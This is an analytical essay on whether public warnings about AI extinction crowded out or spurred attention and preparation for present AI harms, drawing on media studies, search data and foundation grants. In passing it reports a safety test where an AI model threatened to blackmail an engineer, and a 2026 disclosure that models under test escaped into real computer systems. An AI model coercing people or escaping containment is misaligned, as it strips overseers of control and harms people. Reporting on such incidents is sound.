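# Did public warnings about extreme AI risk help or hinder practical preparation?

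## The warnings and the dispute over their effects

Since early 2023, prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company chiefs and campaigners have issued catastrophe warnings, which are public statements that AI could wipe out humanity, slip permanently out of human control, or cause a comparable disaster. Many of the people who issue these warnings also build the technology.

The warnings also started a dispute about their side effects. Critics hold that talk of extinction drew attention and money away from harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, and that it delayed practical preparation. Others reply that the warnings are a large part of why governments started preparing at all. Both sides have mostly asserted these causal claims without supporting evidence.

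Practical preparation means measures that help a society cope with AI: retraining, income support, changes in schooling, and public bodies able to test AI systems, regulate them and respond when something goes wrong. It excludes research on making the models themselves more controllable, however useful, as well as speeches, pledges and bills that have not passed. The definition still covers very different measures, such as a government laboratory that tests AI models for knowledge of bioweapons and wage insurance for laid-off accountants. A warning about extinction could easily lead a government to set up the laboratory without helping the accountants.

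### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is best remembered for its question about losing control of civilisation, but in the same paragraph the signatories asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and whether to "automate away all the jobs". They also called for new regulators, liability for harm done by AI and, as a form of practical preparation, "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption.

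On 29 March *Time* magazine ran Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for some two decades, thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted large training runs to end everywhere and nuclear states to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce this. His plan to "shut it all down" did not include retraining schemes for workers.

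Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Hinton, then 75, had pioneered the neural networks behind tools like ChatGPT. He said it was hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things (Fortune, 2023). Sara Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management that he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He now thought digital intelligence might eventually threaten humanity. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, he also talked about fake images and workers whom AI might make obsolete in the interview that made the news.

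Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called only for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories gave it its force. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No Meta leaders signed. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, talked about grappling with "immediate AI risks" such as misinformation alongside the risk of extinction.

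Two years later, one of those signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, warned instead about jobs. In an interview that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 28 May 2025, he forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. "The first step is warn," he said, and he hoped to jolt government and rival companies into preparing. He floated a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue to the government for redistribution. The article also mentioned retraining programmes and a joint congressional committee on AI.

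In January 2026 Amodei covered both subjects in one long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it on 26 January as a warning to the world, with "massive job loss" first on the list. In the essay, Amodei considers what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027. He puts economic disruption fourth of five dangers, after AI systems acting on hostile goals, terrorists using them for mass destruction, and dictators or companies using them to seize power, and before indirect effects. His remedies for economic disruption include real-time data on displaced workers, finding new roles for staff inside their companies, philanthropy, and progressive taxation that might fall on AI companies in particular.

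Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei softened his forecast about jobs in May 2026, when he suggested that workers might do ten times more of the work that AI doesn't take over. In June he hardened it again and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts making the accusation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

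Amodei's 2025 interview should be counted separately from the extinction statement, although he also signed the statement. In the interview, he warned that AI could soon displace many workers. Job loss is on the list of present harms, so his warning is itself attention to a present harm. If a researcher counted every alarming remark by an AI executive as "doom" and found that news coverage of jobs rose whenever doom did, fear of extinction would seem to have increased concern for workers. The finding would show only that newspapers write about jobs when executives talk about jobs. A mixed count can also hide one topic displacing the other in the news. If stories about jobs pushed out stories about extinction in 2025, the total would hardly have changed.

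The warnings can be sorted by content, up to a point, but not by speaker, because the same people issue both kinds. Yudkowsky's article and the one-sentence statement are the clearest examples of a catastrophe warning. The pause letter and Hinton's interview mix the two kinds, so a public reaction to either is weak evidence about the effect of extinction talk by itself. Even the Axios interview isn't entirely of one kind, since the reporters broke off to describe a safety test in which Anthropic's newest model had threatened to blackmail an engineer.

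### The distraction hypothesis

Researchers already working on AI's social harms objected to the pause letter at once, saying that its signatories had put disproportionate weight on speculation (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*). On 15 May 2023 two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), responded to Hinton by urging people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to the problems of today. These complaints grew into the distraction hypothesis, the view that catastrophe warnings crowd out concern about present harms, or action on them.

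1. Attention is finite. The public, newsrooms and legislatures can take in only so much about AI at a time, and money for AI's problems is limited too.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of that attention.
3. That share comes out of what present harms would otherwise have received.
4. Policy and funding follow attention, so present harms end up with weaker rules and less money.

Hardly anyone who holds the view spells out all four steps. Blake Richards and three co-authors, in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, made the fullest case that attention is finite. They argued that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about what to attend to, so they focus on the same things. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in June 2023 that a "ghost story" was being used to hijack attention from the problem regulators needed to solve.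 The AI accountability researcher Deborah Raji said that month that the sci-fi narrative distracts from tractable areas where work could begin today. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, reached the last step in October, when she spoke of a shift in "valuable resources and legislative attention". But she was objecting only to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, which Hendrycks, who asked for action on both, had not done.

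The most prominent version is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine feeds an arms race between nations, which suits AI companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Neither complaint assumes that attention is scarce, since extinction talk could benefit the industry even if it did not reduce coverage of biased algorithms.

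The hypothesis had support within the industry as well as among its critics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". This position was at least as convenient for Meta, which did not sign the extinction statement, as the statement may have been for the companies that did.

According to Bristow and colleagues, people working on present harms also complain about money and careers. They see the extinction camp as better at recruiting students, placing sympathisers in influential posts and shaping how governments frame the issue. People in the extinction camp dispute that this imbalance exists.

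Of the four steps, the most important and least defended is the claim that the attention is taken from *present harms*. Even if attention is finite, an hour spent reading about AI takeover might replace an hour on football instead of an hour on biased hiring software. The critics' own writing suggests other topics that might lose attention. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply posted one day after the extinction statement, weighed AI against the pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change. If those were the competitors, extinction talk may have drawn attention away from climate change without drawing any from present harms.

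### The replies

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic answer in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the argument from press articles, and their version differs from the one above. In their version, talk of extinction raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. According to this version, if extinction talk has those effects, it distracts from present harms.

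Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk, because it excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they dominate policy debates in most industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that AI companies steer the conversation to the far future. They point to Google, whose chief executive publicly called the biased output of the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk.

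They concede at the end that warnings could cause some distraction if they were abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and played down current harms. There may also be trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data might be a priority on one view of the risk and ineffective on another.

Much of this persuades, though it mostly answers the charge that the industry benefits. Someone who rests the case on scarce attention can agree that ChatGPT caused the investment boom and carry on unmoved. And the ChatGPT explanation cuts both ways. If ChatGPT lifted interest in everything to do with AI, then steady or growing interest in present harms, which Swoboda and colleagues cite in their favour, doesn't show that nothing was lost. It might have grown faster. (Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

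The philosopher Huw Price criticized the *Nature* editorial directly, first with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The second paper starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that as a crude ceiling on the acceptable chance of an AI disaster that threatens the species. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want to set extinction aside. They must be extremely sure, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could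 not have had the expertise to be.

That is a good argument for taking extinction seriously, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because a risk can deserve attention and still take that attention from something else. Price briefly addresses this point, granting that time and money are limited. He thinks this favours handling near and distant risks together, partly because present choices about technology constrain later ones. Whether governments actually do this is an empirical question.

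The opposite hypothesis, catalysis, is that attention to one risk *increases* the attention another receives. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *Time*, the AI researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that people should discuss both current and future risks, and that work on today's problems could help prevent tomorrow's. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that catalysis could occur because extinction is such a broad danger that thinking about it brings many smaller dangers to mind. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps support many of the same policies, and an auditor who can force a company to open its model to inspection is useful whether the worry is discrimination or sabotage.

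### From a warning to lasting capacity

A warning leads to preparation only through several steps. Journalists have to cover it, and readers have to worry enough that some of them want something done. The issue then has to reach the political agenda, the short list of problems that officials take seriously at a given time. Officials have to adopt measures, and those measures have to turn into capacity, meaning staff, budgets and legal powers that last after the alarm has died down. Crowding out and catalysis lead to different expectations at each step.

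| Step | If warnings crowd out | If warnings catalyse |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Stories on bias, surveillance or jobs grow less than they otherwise would | Those stories grow more, often inside articles about extinction |
| Public worry | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | They worry more about both |
| Willingness to act | People support only measures against extinction | People support regulators and retraining as well |
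| Political agenda | Hearings on catastrophe use up time that bias or jobs would have had | Officials whom catastrophe drew in go on to take up jobs and schools |
| Adopted measures | Laws cover the most powerful models and pass over workers | Laws carry provisions on both |
| Lasting capacity | Money and staff go to catastrophe work while other programmes stand still | Bodies set up for one risk take on others, and survive |

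Warnings about extreme risk may compete with other AI concerns more in legislatures and the press than in public opinion. A committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a front page has a fixed size, but people don't have a fixed amount of worry. Public worry about every AI risk could plausibly rise while the political agenda narrowed to one or two of them. Survey experiments can test whether people hold two fears at once, but the results tell us little about how a legislature divides its attention.

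A third possibility is that the warnings hurt preparation by discrediting concern about AI in general, including concern about both extinction and present harms. Amodei argues in his essay that during the peak of worry in 2023–2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", that their quasi-religious language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he signed the extinction statement, runs an AI company and prefers light rules for now. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a test that only compares one risk's share with another's would miss it.

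### The missing comparison case

Crowding out and catalysis both depend on how much attention a risk would have received without the warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that coverage of algorithmic bias grew by 40% in the year after the extinction statement. The warnings crowded out some coverage if it would otherwise have grown by 60%, and helped if it would have grown by 20%. Nobody can observe how 2023 to 2026 would have gone without the warnings.

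Comparing preparation before and after the warnings does not settle the question either, because the warnings came alongside events that could have produced the same response. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the pause letter came eight days after GPT-4. The Axios article that carried Amodei's forecast also reported 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 corporate job cuts at Walmart and 500 at CrowdStrike. It is doubtful that AI caused job losses on any significant scale, but layoffs can frighten people whatever their cause. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg notes that McCrory did see softer hiring of young workers in exposed occupations. Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models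 under test had escaped and got into real computer systems. A senator who took up AI that autumn might have been responding to a researcher's resignation or to the break-ins.

Warnings and worry can also share a cause. Progress in AI prompts experts to issue warnings and makes parents, unions and ministers nervous, so warnings and worry may rise together even if the warnings don't add to the worry.

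Some methods partly get around this problem. An experimenter can show a catastrophe warning to a random half of a survey sample, which measures the warning's immediate effect on readers' worry. Weekly data on news coverage or searches can show whether attention to one topic falls as attention to another rises, though a new model release in the same week can distort the results. Effects on policy are harder to test. Legislators decide whether to fund retraining and regulators, and researchers cannot rerun 2023 without the extinction statement for a random half of them.

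## News coverage, search interest and funding

Most people who hear warnings of AI catastrophe hear them through the news, so news coverage is the first place where talk of extinction could displace stories about bias or jobs. Researchers have counted and categorized AI news stories several times since ChatGPT's release, but seldom with this dispute in mind.

### How issues gain and lose attention

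Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than it influences what they think of them. The classic test is a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The answers matched the issues emphasised in the local news almost perfectly. If AI is similar, a newspaper that runs ten stories on extinction and two on hiring software could make extinction the issue people argue about without convincing anyone that it is likely.

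A match like that can't show whether coverage shapes public concern or follows it, since editors also print what their readers already care about. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes Swedish research that followed opinion over time. The public came to see issues with more coverage as more important, except when those issues were low on the media's agenda. So a topic may need a good deal of coverage before it affects public opinion, and it matters whether extinction ever got that much.

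Attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that American interest in a problem tends to rise and fall whether or not the problem gets better. He called this the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and may be at its worst, but it alarms only experts and interest groups.
2. Dramatic events then bring alarmed discovery, along with a cheerful belief that society can fix the problem quickly.
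3. People realise what a fix would cost, and that some of them benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored. By now some other issue is usually reaching stage two and competing for attention.
5. The problem enters a long limbo with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention than it did at the start, and the agencies and programmes that governments created in stage two mostly survive.

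Concern about extinction from AI fits the early stages well. Yudkowsky and a few others had been alarmed for two decades before the events of spring 2023 drew public attention. The optimism about a quick fix fits less well. In stage four, a new issue crowds out an old one, as in the distraction hypothesis, but people are already tiring of the old issue when the new one arrives. Stage five gives a reason not to judge warnings by headlines alone, because an agency created during a surge of public interest can outlast it.

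### Share and amount

Suppose a country's newspapers run 100 articles about AI in a month, 40 of them about jobs. A year later, after a string of catastrophe warnings, they run 250 in a month, 70 of them about jobs. The share of articles about jobs has fallen from 40% to 28%, but the number of such articles has risen by 75%. A critic of the warnings could accurately cite the fall in share, and a defender the rise in number.

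Whether the number of stories about jobs or their share of AI coverage matters more depends on how much people read. Someone who reads everything about AI now reads far more about jobs, but someone who reads ten AI stories a month, picked roughly at random, used to see four about jobs and now sees about three.

Neither figure settles whether the warnings did harm, which depends on how many job stories the newspapers would have printed without them.

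For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it. They used software to tag sentences about AI by the kind of situation involved. The share of articles with at least one sentence on danger or a related theme, such as crime, weapons or deception, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying the monthly averages by these shares gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after it.

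Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after, and noted whether AI was the source of the danger. One found that it was in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Vague, unspecified threats, the closest thing in the data to talk of extinction, about doubled and accounted for part of the rise. The share of sentences about more specific dangers from AI, such as fraud and abuse, also rose, from 22% to 36% by one annotator's count and from 15% to 37% by the other's.

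This is only weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement. The later six months include the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, but also ChatGPT's first months, when students were using it to cheat and fraudsters were starting to use it. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to know which events caused which changes.

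### How much of the news was about extinction

The widest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 27 countries. The researchers began with about 1.2 million links to English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only those from national news outlets with a known political leaning and retrieved the text of 42,853 articles. Most of the rest were behind paywalls or no longer available. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI and summarised each harm.

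Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o sorted the rest less well, with an F1 score of only 0.60 against the hand-sorted sample. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers therefore kept only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. "Existential" here means threats to humanity's survival, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests.

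| Share of articles reporting a harm | All regions | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, political manipulation) | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance) | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech) | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

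The sixth category, environmental harm, appeared in only 1.9% of the articles that reported a harm. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of them and discrimination in 13%, so even bias, the subject critics most feared would be neglected, appeared in nearly twice as many articles as extinction. Existential harms appeared in less than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

These numbers make it hard to believe that extinction dominated the news in 2023 and 2024, but they have three limitations. An article can fall into several categories, so some articles in the 7% on existential risk also discussed jobs. The count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 30. Most seriously, Allaham and colleagues report one total for nearly three years, with no separate figures for before and after the warnings. Coverage of extinction could still have displaced some coverage of bias,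 though not much, because its share was small.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a narrower comparison by the same researchers, using the same news database and the same months. It covers 12,385 articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did far better than in the earlier study, with an F1 score of 0.90 against 300 summaries that the researchers had sorted themselves. In the US, 37.3% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1% malicious use, and 20.0% "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

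The 20% doesn't contradict the 6.7% in the table, because the safety category includes chatbots with guardrails that are easy to get around as well as extinction. The 20% is therefore not the share of American news about extreme AI risk.

The comparison between American outlets is more suggestive of warnings about extreme risk crowding out coverage of other harms, but a simpler explanation is that editors pick the AI stories that suit their politics. When the most right-leaning outlets wrote about AI safety, they wrote about mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that don't work properly. The most right-leaning outlets also gave socioeconomic and environmental harms their smallest share of coverage, 25.7%, against 40.2% at outlets just right of centre. Yet they gave discrimination and toxic content their largest share, 36.1%, often in complaints that chatbots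 favour the left.

### Opinion pages, and what extinction stories might replace

Opinion pages are a better place than news pages to look for competition for attention between AI risks, because their contributors choose what to be alarmed about. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, of which only 74 were really about it. Three academics, all native speakers, divided up the 74 and judged whether risk was part of the main argument. The argument centred on short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition in policing, in 31 pieces and on long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats, in 11. The other 32 weren't about risk.

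After ChatGPT, short-term pieces multiplied much faster than long-term ones. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces by themselves and two more with people from industry. A single mathematician accounted for four. None of the 11 came from politicians, computer scientists or people from non-governmental organisations. With numbers this small, one prolific professor can change the results considerably, but these counts don't show extinction dominating the debate.

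In the Swedish sample, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran a piece on 18 February 2023 accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, had co-written the second piece, so a colleague coded it to avoid a conflict of interest. Whether or not it was a direct reply, the second piece argues the distraction hypothesis, but it is also coverage of present problems that talk of extinction helped to prompt.

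If extinction stories displaced other coverage, it may well have been product news. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviews the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 study of British media, nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry. A review of 30 studies found coverage to be largely positive and economic in its framing. Most of this research predates ChatGPT. Nielsen also cites an opposite complaint from the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that journalists foreground extinction and so divert attention from discrimination and inequality. Both can be true of different newsrooms. But where most AI coverage is about launches and investment, an editor can add stories on extinction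 without cutting the few on bias.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, also found that they stressed AI's everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. However, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which found that all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Images of catastrophe therefore appeared even in articles that were not about catastrophe.

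### What coverage did to readers

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested agenda-setting on AI more directly than any other study here. They gathered 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed a panel of Dutch adults repeatedly over the same months. They roughly estimated each person's exposure by multiplying how often the person used each outlet by how much that outlet had written about ChatGPT in the four weeks before the survey.

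Exposure to coverage made people aware of ChatGPT but did not change what they thought of it. Among people who hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that 45% of those with light exposure and 54% of those with heavy exposure would learn of it by the next survey. Readers of more negative coverage grew no more pessimistic about ChatGPT's effect on society, and the panel as a whole became slightly more positive. Coverage rose and then gradually declined within the ten months, as Downs would have expected.

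This is close to the textbook result that news coverage influences which issues people think about, but not their opinions on them. However, the study concerned ChatGPT, not extinction, and the researchers asked about reading habits only in the first survey. It gives little support to the idea that a few months of alarming articles reshaped Dutch opinion in either direction.

### Searches, followers and grants

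In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and considers himself closer to the extinction camp than to its critics, examined the distraction hypothesis, which holds that concern about extinction has drawn attention or money away from present harms. He looked at new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. He calls each kind of evidence weak by itself but thinks that together they give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. The policies belong to later steps, while the other evidence concerns attention and funding.

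His search analysis uses Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. In the model, general interest in AI drives both searches about extinction and searches about present harms and the people who campaign on them. Searches about extinction may also affect the other searches directly. He therefore holds general interest in AI constant and tests whether searches about a topic such as copyright are higher or lower than expected when searches about extinction are high. The result is a causal effect only if nothing outside the model influences both kinds of search.

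He measures the effects in standard deviations, the usual yardstick for how much a quantity varies. An effect of 0.3 would lift a topic from its middling level to about the 62nd percentile, which he regards as fairly weak. Of 14 topics, people and organisations, ten showed no effect that he could distinguish from zero. The other four split evenly:

- Copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval −0.44 to −0.10).
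- "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02).
- The Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49).
- Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4 (0.20 to 0.59).

So the critics gained while two of their subjects lost a little. Perhaps extinction stories led readers to look up the people who dismissed the idea. The copyright figure is the best evidence for crowding out in the analysis. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023, but Grunewald's model implies that they would have risen further without the interest in extinction, so the amount of searching alone is misleading. However, people also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

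Searches rose for 11 of the 14 topics after that spring. Grunewald offers three explanations and can't choose between them. The topic of extinction may have had no effect, may have stopped getting attention itself, or may have had an effect that something else outweighed. He also says his causal model is not accurate, because it probably leaves out other influences. For example, a court case over training data would increase searches for copyright in a week when extinction happened to get little attention.

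His own check suggests the model is less reliable than he acknowledges. Interest in extinction should raise interest in people who warn of it, and for most of them it did, but the increase was 0.3 for the AI researcher Stuart Russell and only 0.1 for Yudkowsky. The estimated increase for Bender was four times Yudkowsky's, even though Yudkowsky had just called in *Time* for AI to be shut down, so the estimates reflect much besides interest in extinction.

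People who campaign on present harms kept gaining Twitter followers during and after the alarm of spring 2023, seemingly faster than before, and Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump around that time. This fits catalysis, or at least publicity through controversy. But follower counts are an indirect measure of attention to campaigners, which is itself an indirect measure of attention to the harms. Because the totals rarely fall, crowding out could show up only as slower growth.

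To study funding, Grunewald looked at grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to three groups that work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The table compares the grants from 2021 and 2023.

| Recipient | Funder | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years |
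| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | none listed | $0.50m over 2 years |
| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30m | none listed |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Ford | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | MacArthur | $1.00m over 2 years | none listed |
| Total | | $3.07m | $3.28m |

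The individual renewals look generous, and several cover fewer years than the grants they followed, but the totals are nearly flat. Grunewald claims only that this rules out a collapse in funding. He notes that foundations can take months to make a grant, and longer to change their priorities, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the extinction statement. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable.

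Three groups and two funders are a small sample, and the grants don't show what these groups would have received without competition from work on extinction risk. Finding out would require comparing them with similar charities outside AI or following individual donors who switched causes, and Grunewald did neither.

Grunewald is no more certain about the comparison with environmentalism. People who warn of extinction from AI often argue that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from bird deaths or overfishing. He replies that very few environmentalists care only about immediate harms, and that those few do complain about the focus on climate change. Air pollution contributes to roughly a tenth of deaths worldwide but gets far less attention than climate change. Its share of deaths in richer countries still fell as interest in climate grew, though this could have happened whether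 or not climate change drew attention away from it.

Grunewald ends by calling the whole argument a distraction from the real disagreement, which is about how large the risks are. That may be sound advice for the two camps, but a foundation or ministry with one budget still needs to know whether funding one thing means giving up another.

### The surge of September 2026

All the counts of extinction's share of the news end by October 2024, and extinction received much more attention after that. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that Coxon's thread "soon dominated headlines and cable news", and the public-radio programme On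 the Media ran an episode called *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

There doesn't yet seem to be a published count of how much AI news in September 2026 was about extinction, or of how coverage of jobs and bias changed in the same weeks. The 7% figure from 2022–2024 can't be used as an estimate for that month. If extinction can displace other AI stories at all, the effect should be visible then, since the topic had probably never been so prominent. The month would also be a fairly clean test because the thread has an exact date, although the summer's disclosures of escaped models were still in the news.

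Axios notes that worries about jobs, power bills and data centres had turned Americans against AI long before talk of extinction reached the mainstream. By every available count, extinction was a minor part of the news while those worries were growing, so stories about it did little to cause them and did not stop them.

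## Extinction warnings and worry about present harms

Extinction warnings could make readers care less about bias or jobs even if newspapers covered those issues just as much as before. Someone who has just read that AI might end the human race may find biased hiring software less important. Psychologists have a theory that implies this, and the COVID-19 pandemic let climate researchers test that theory on a large scale. Two political scientists in Zurich later tested the distraction hypothesis directly by showing people headlines about AI.

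### The finite pool of worry

Under the "finite pool of worry" theory, people can only worry so much, so as they worry more about one risk they worry less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who published on it in 1991. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that feelings such as fear move people to protect themselves far more than calculation does. But she warned that if climate scientists frightened the public with vivid pictures of a hotter world, people might worry less about other dangers. She advised scientists and policymakers to think about the whole set of risks they want the public to keep in mind.

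Her main evidence was an experiment she and two colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices at harvest. The second scenario added a seasonal forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that meant a bad growing season. Worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing about politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

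The result is suggestive but has other possible explanations. Some of the fall could be ordinary drift, since the farmers had already rated politics once before they saw the forecast. The correlations may only mean that different farmers had different problems. In Weber's other example, Americans grew more concerned about terrorism after the September 2001 attacks and seemingly less concerned about the environment and civil liberties, but this before-and-after observation has no comparison group.

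The theory supports the distraction hypothesis only if people keep a small separate pool of worry for AI, or if a new worry mainly displaces the worries most like it. Suppose someone has a fixed ten units of worry, with two on losing their job to AI, one on faked videos, and seven on rent, illness and war. An alarming article then leads them to put three units on extinction. If every existing worry shrinks in proportion to its size, jobs and faked videos together lose less than one unit.

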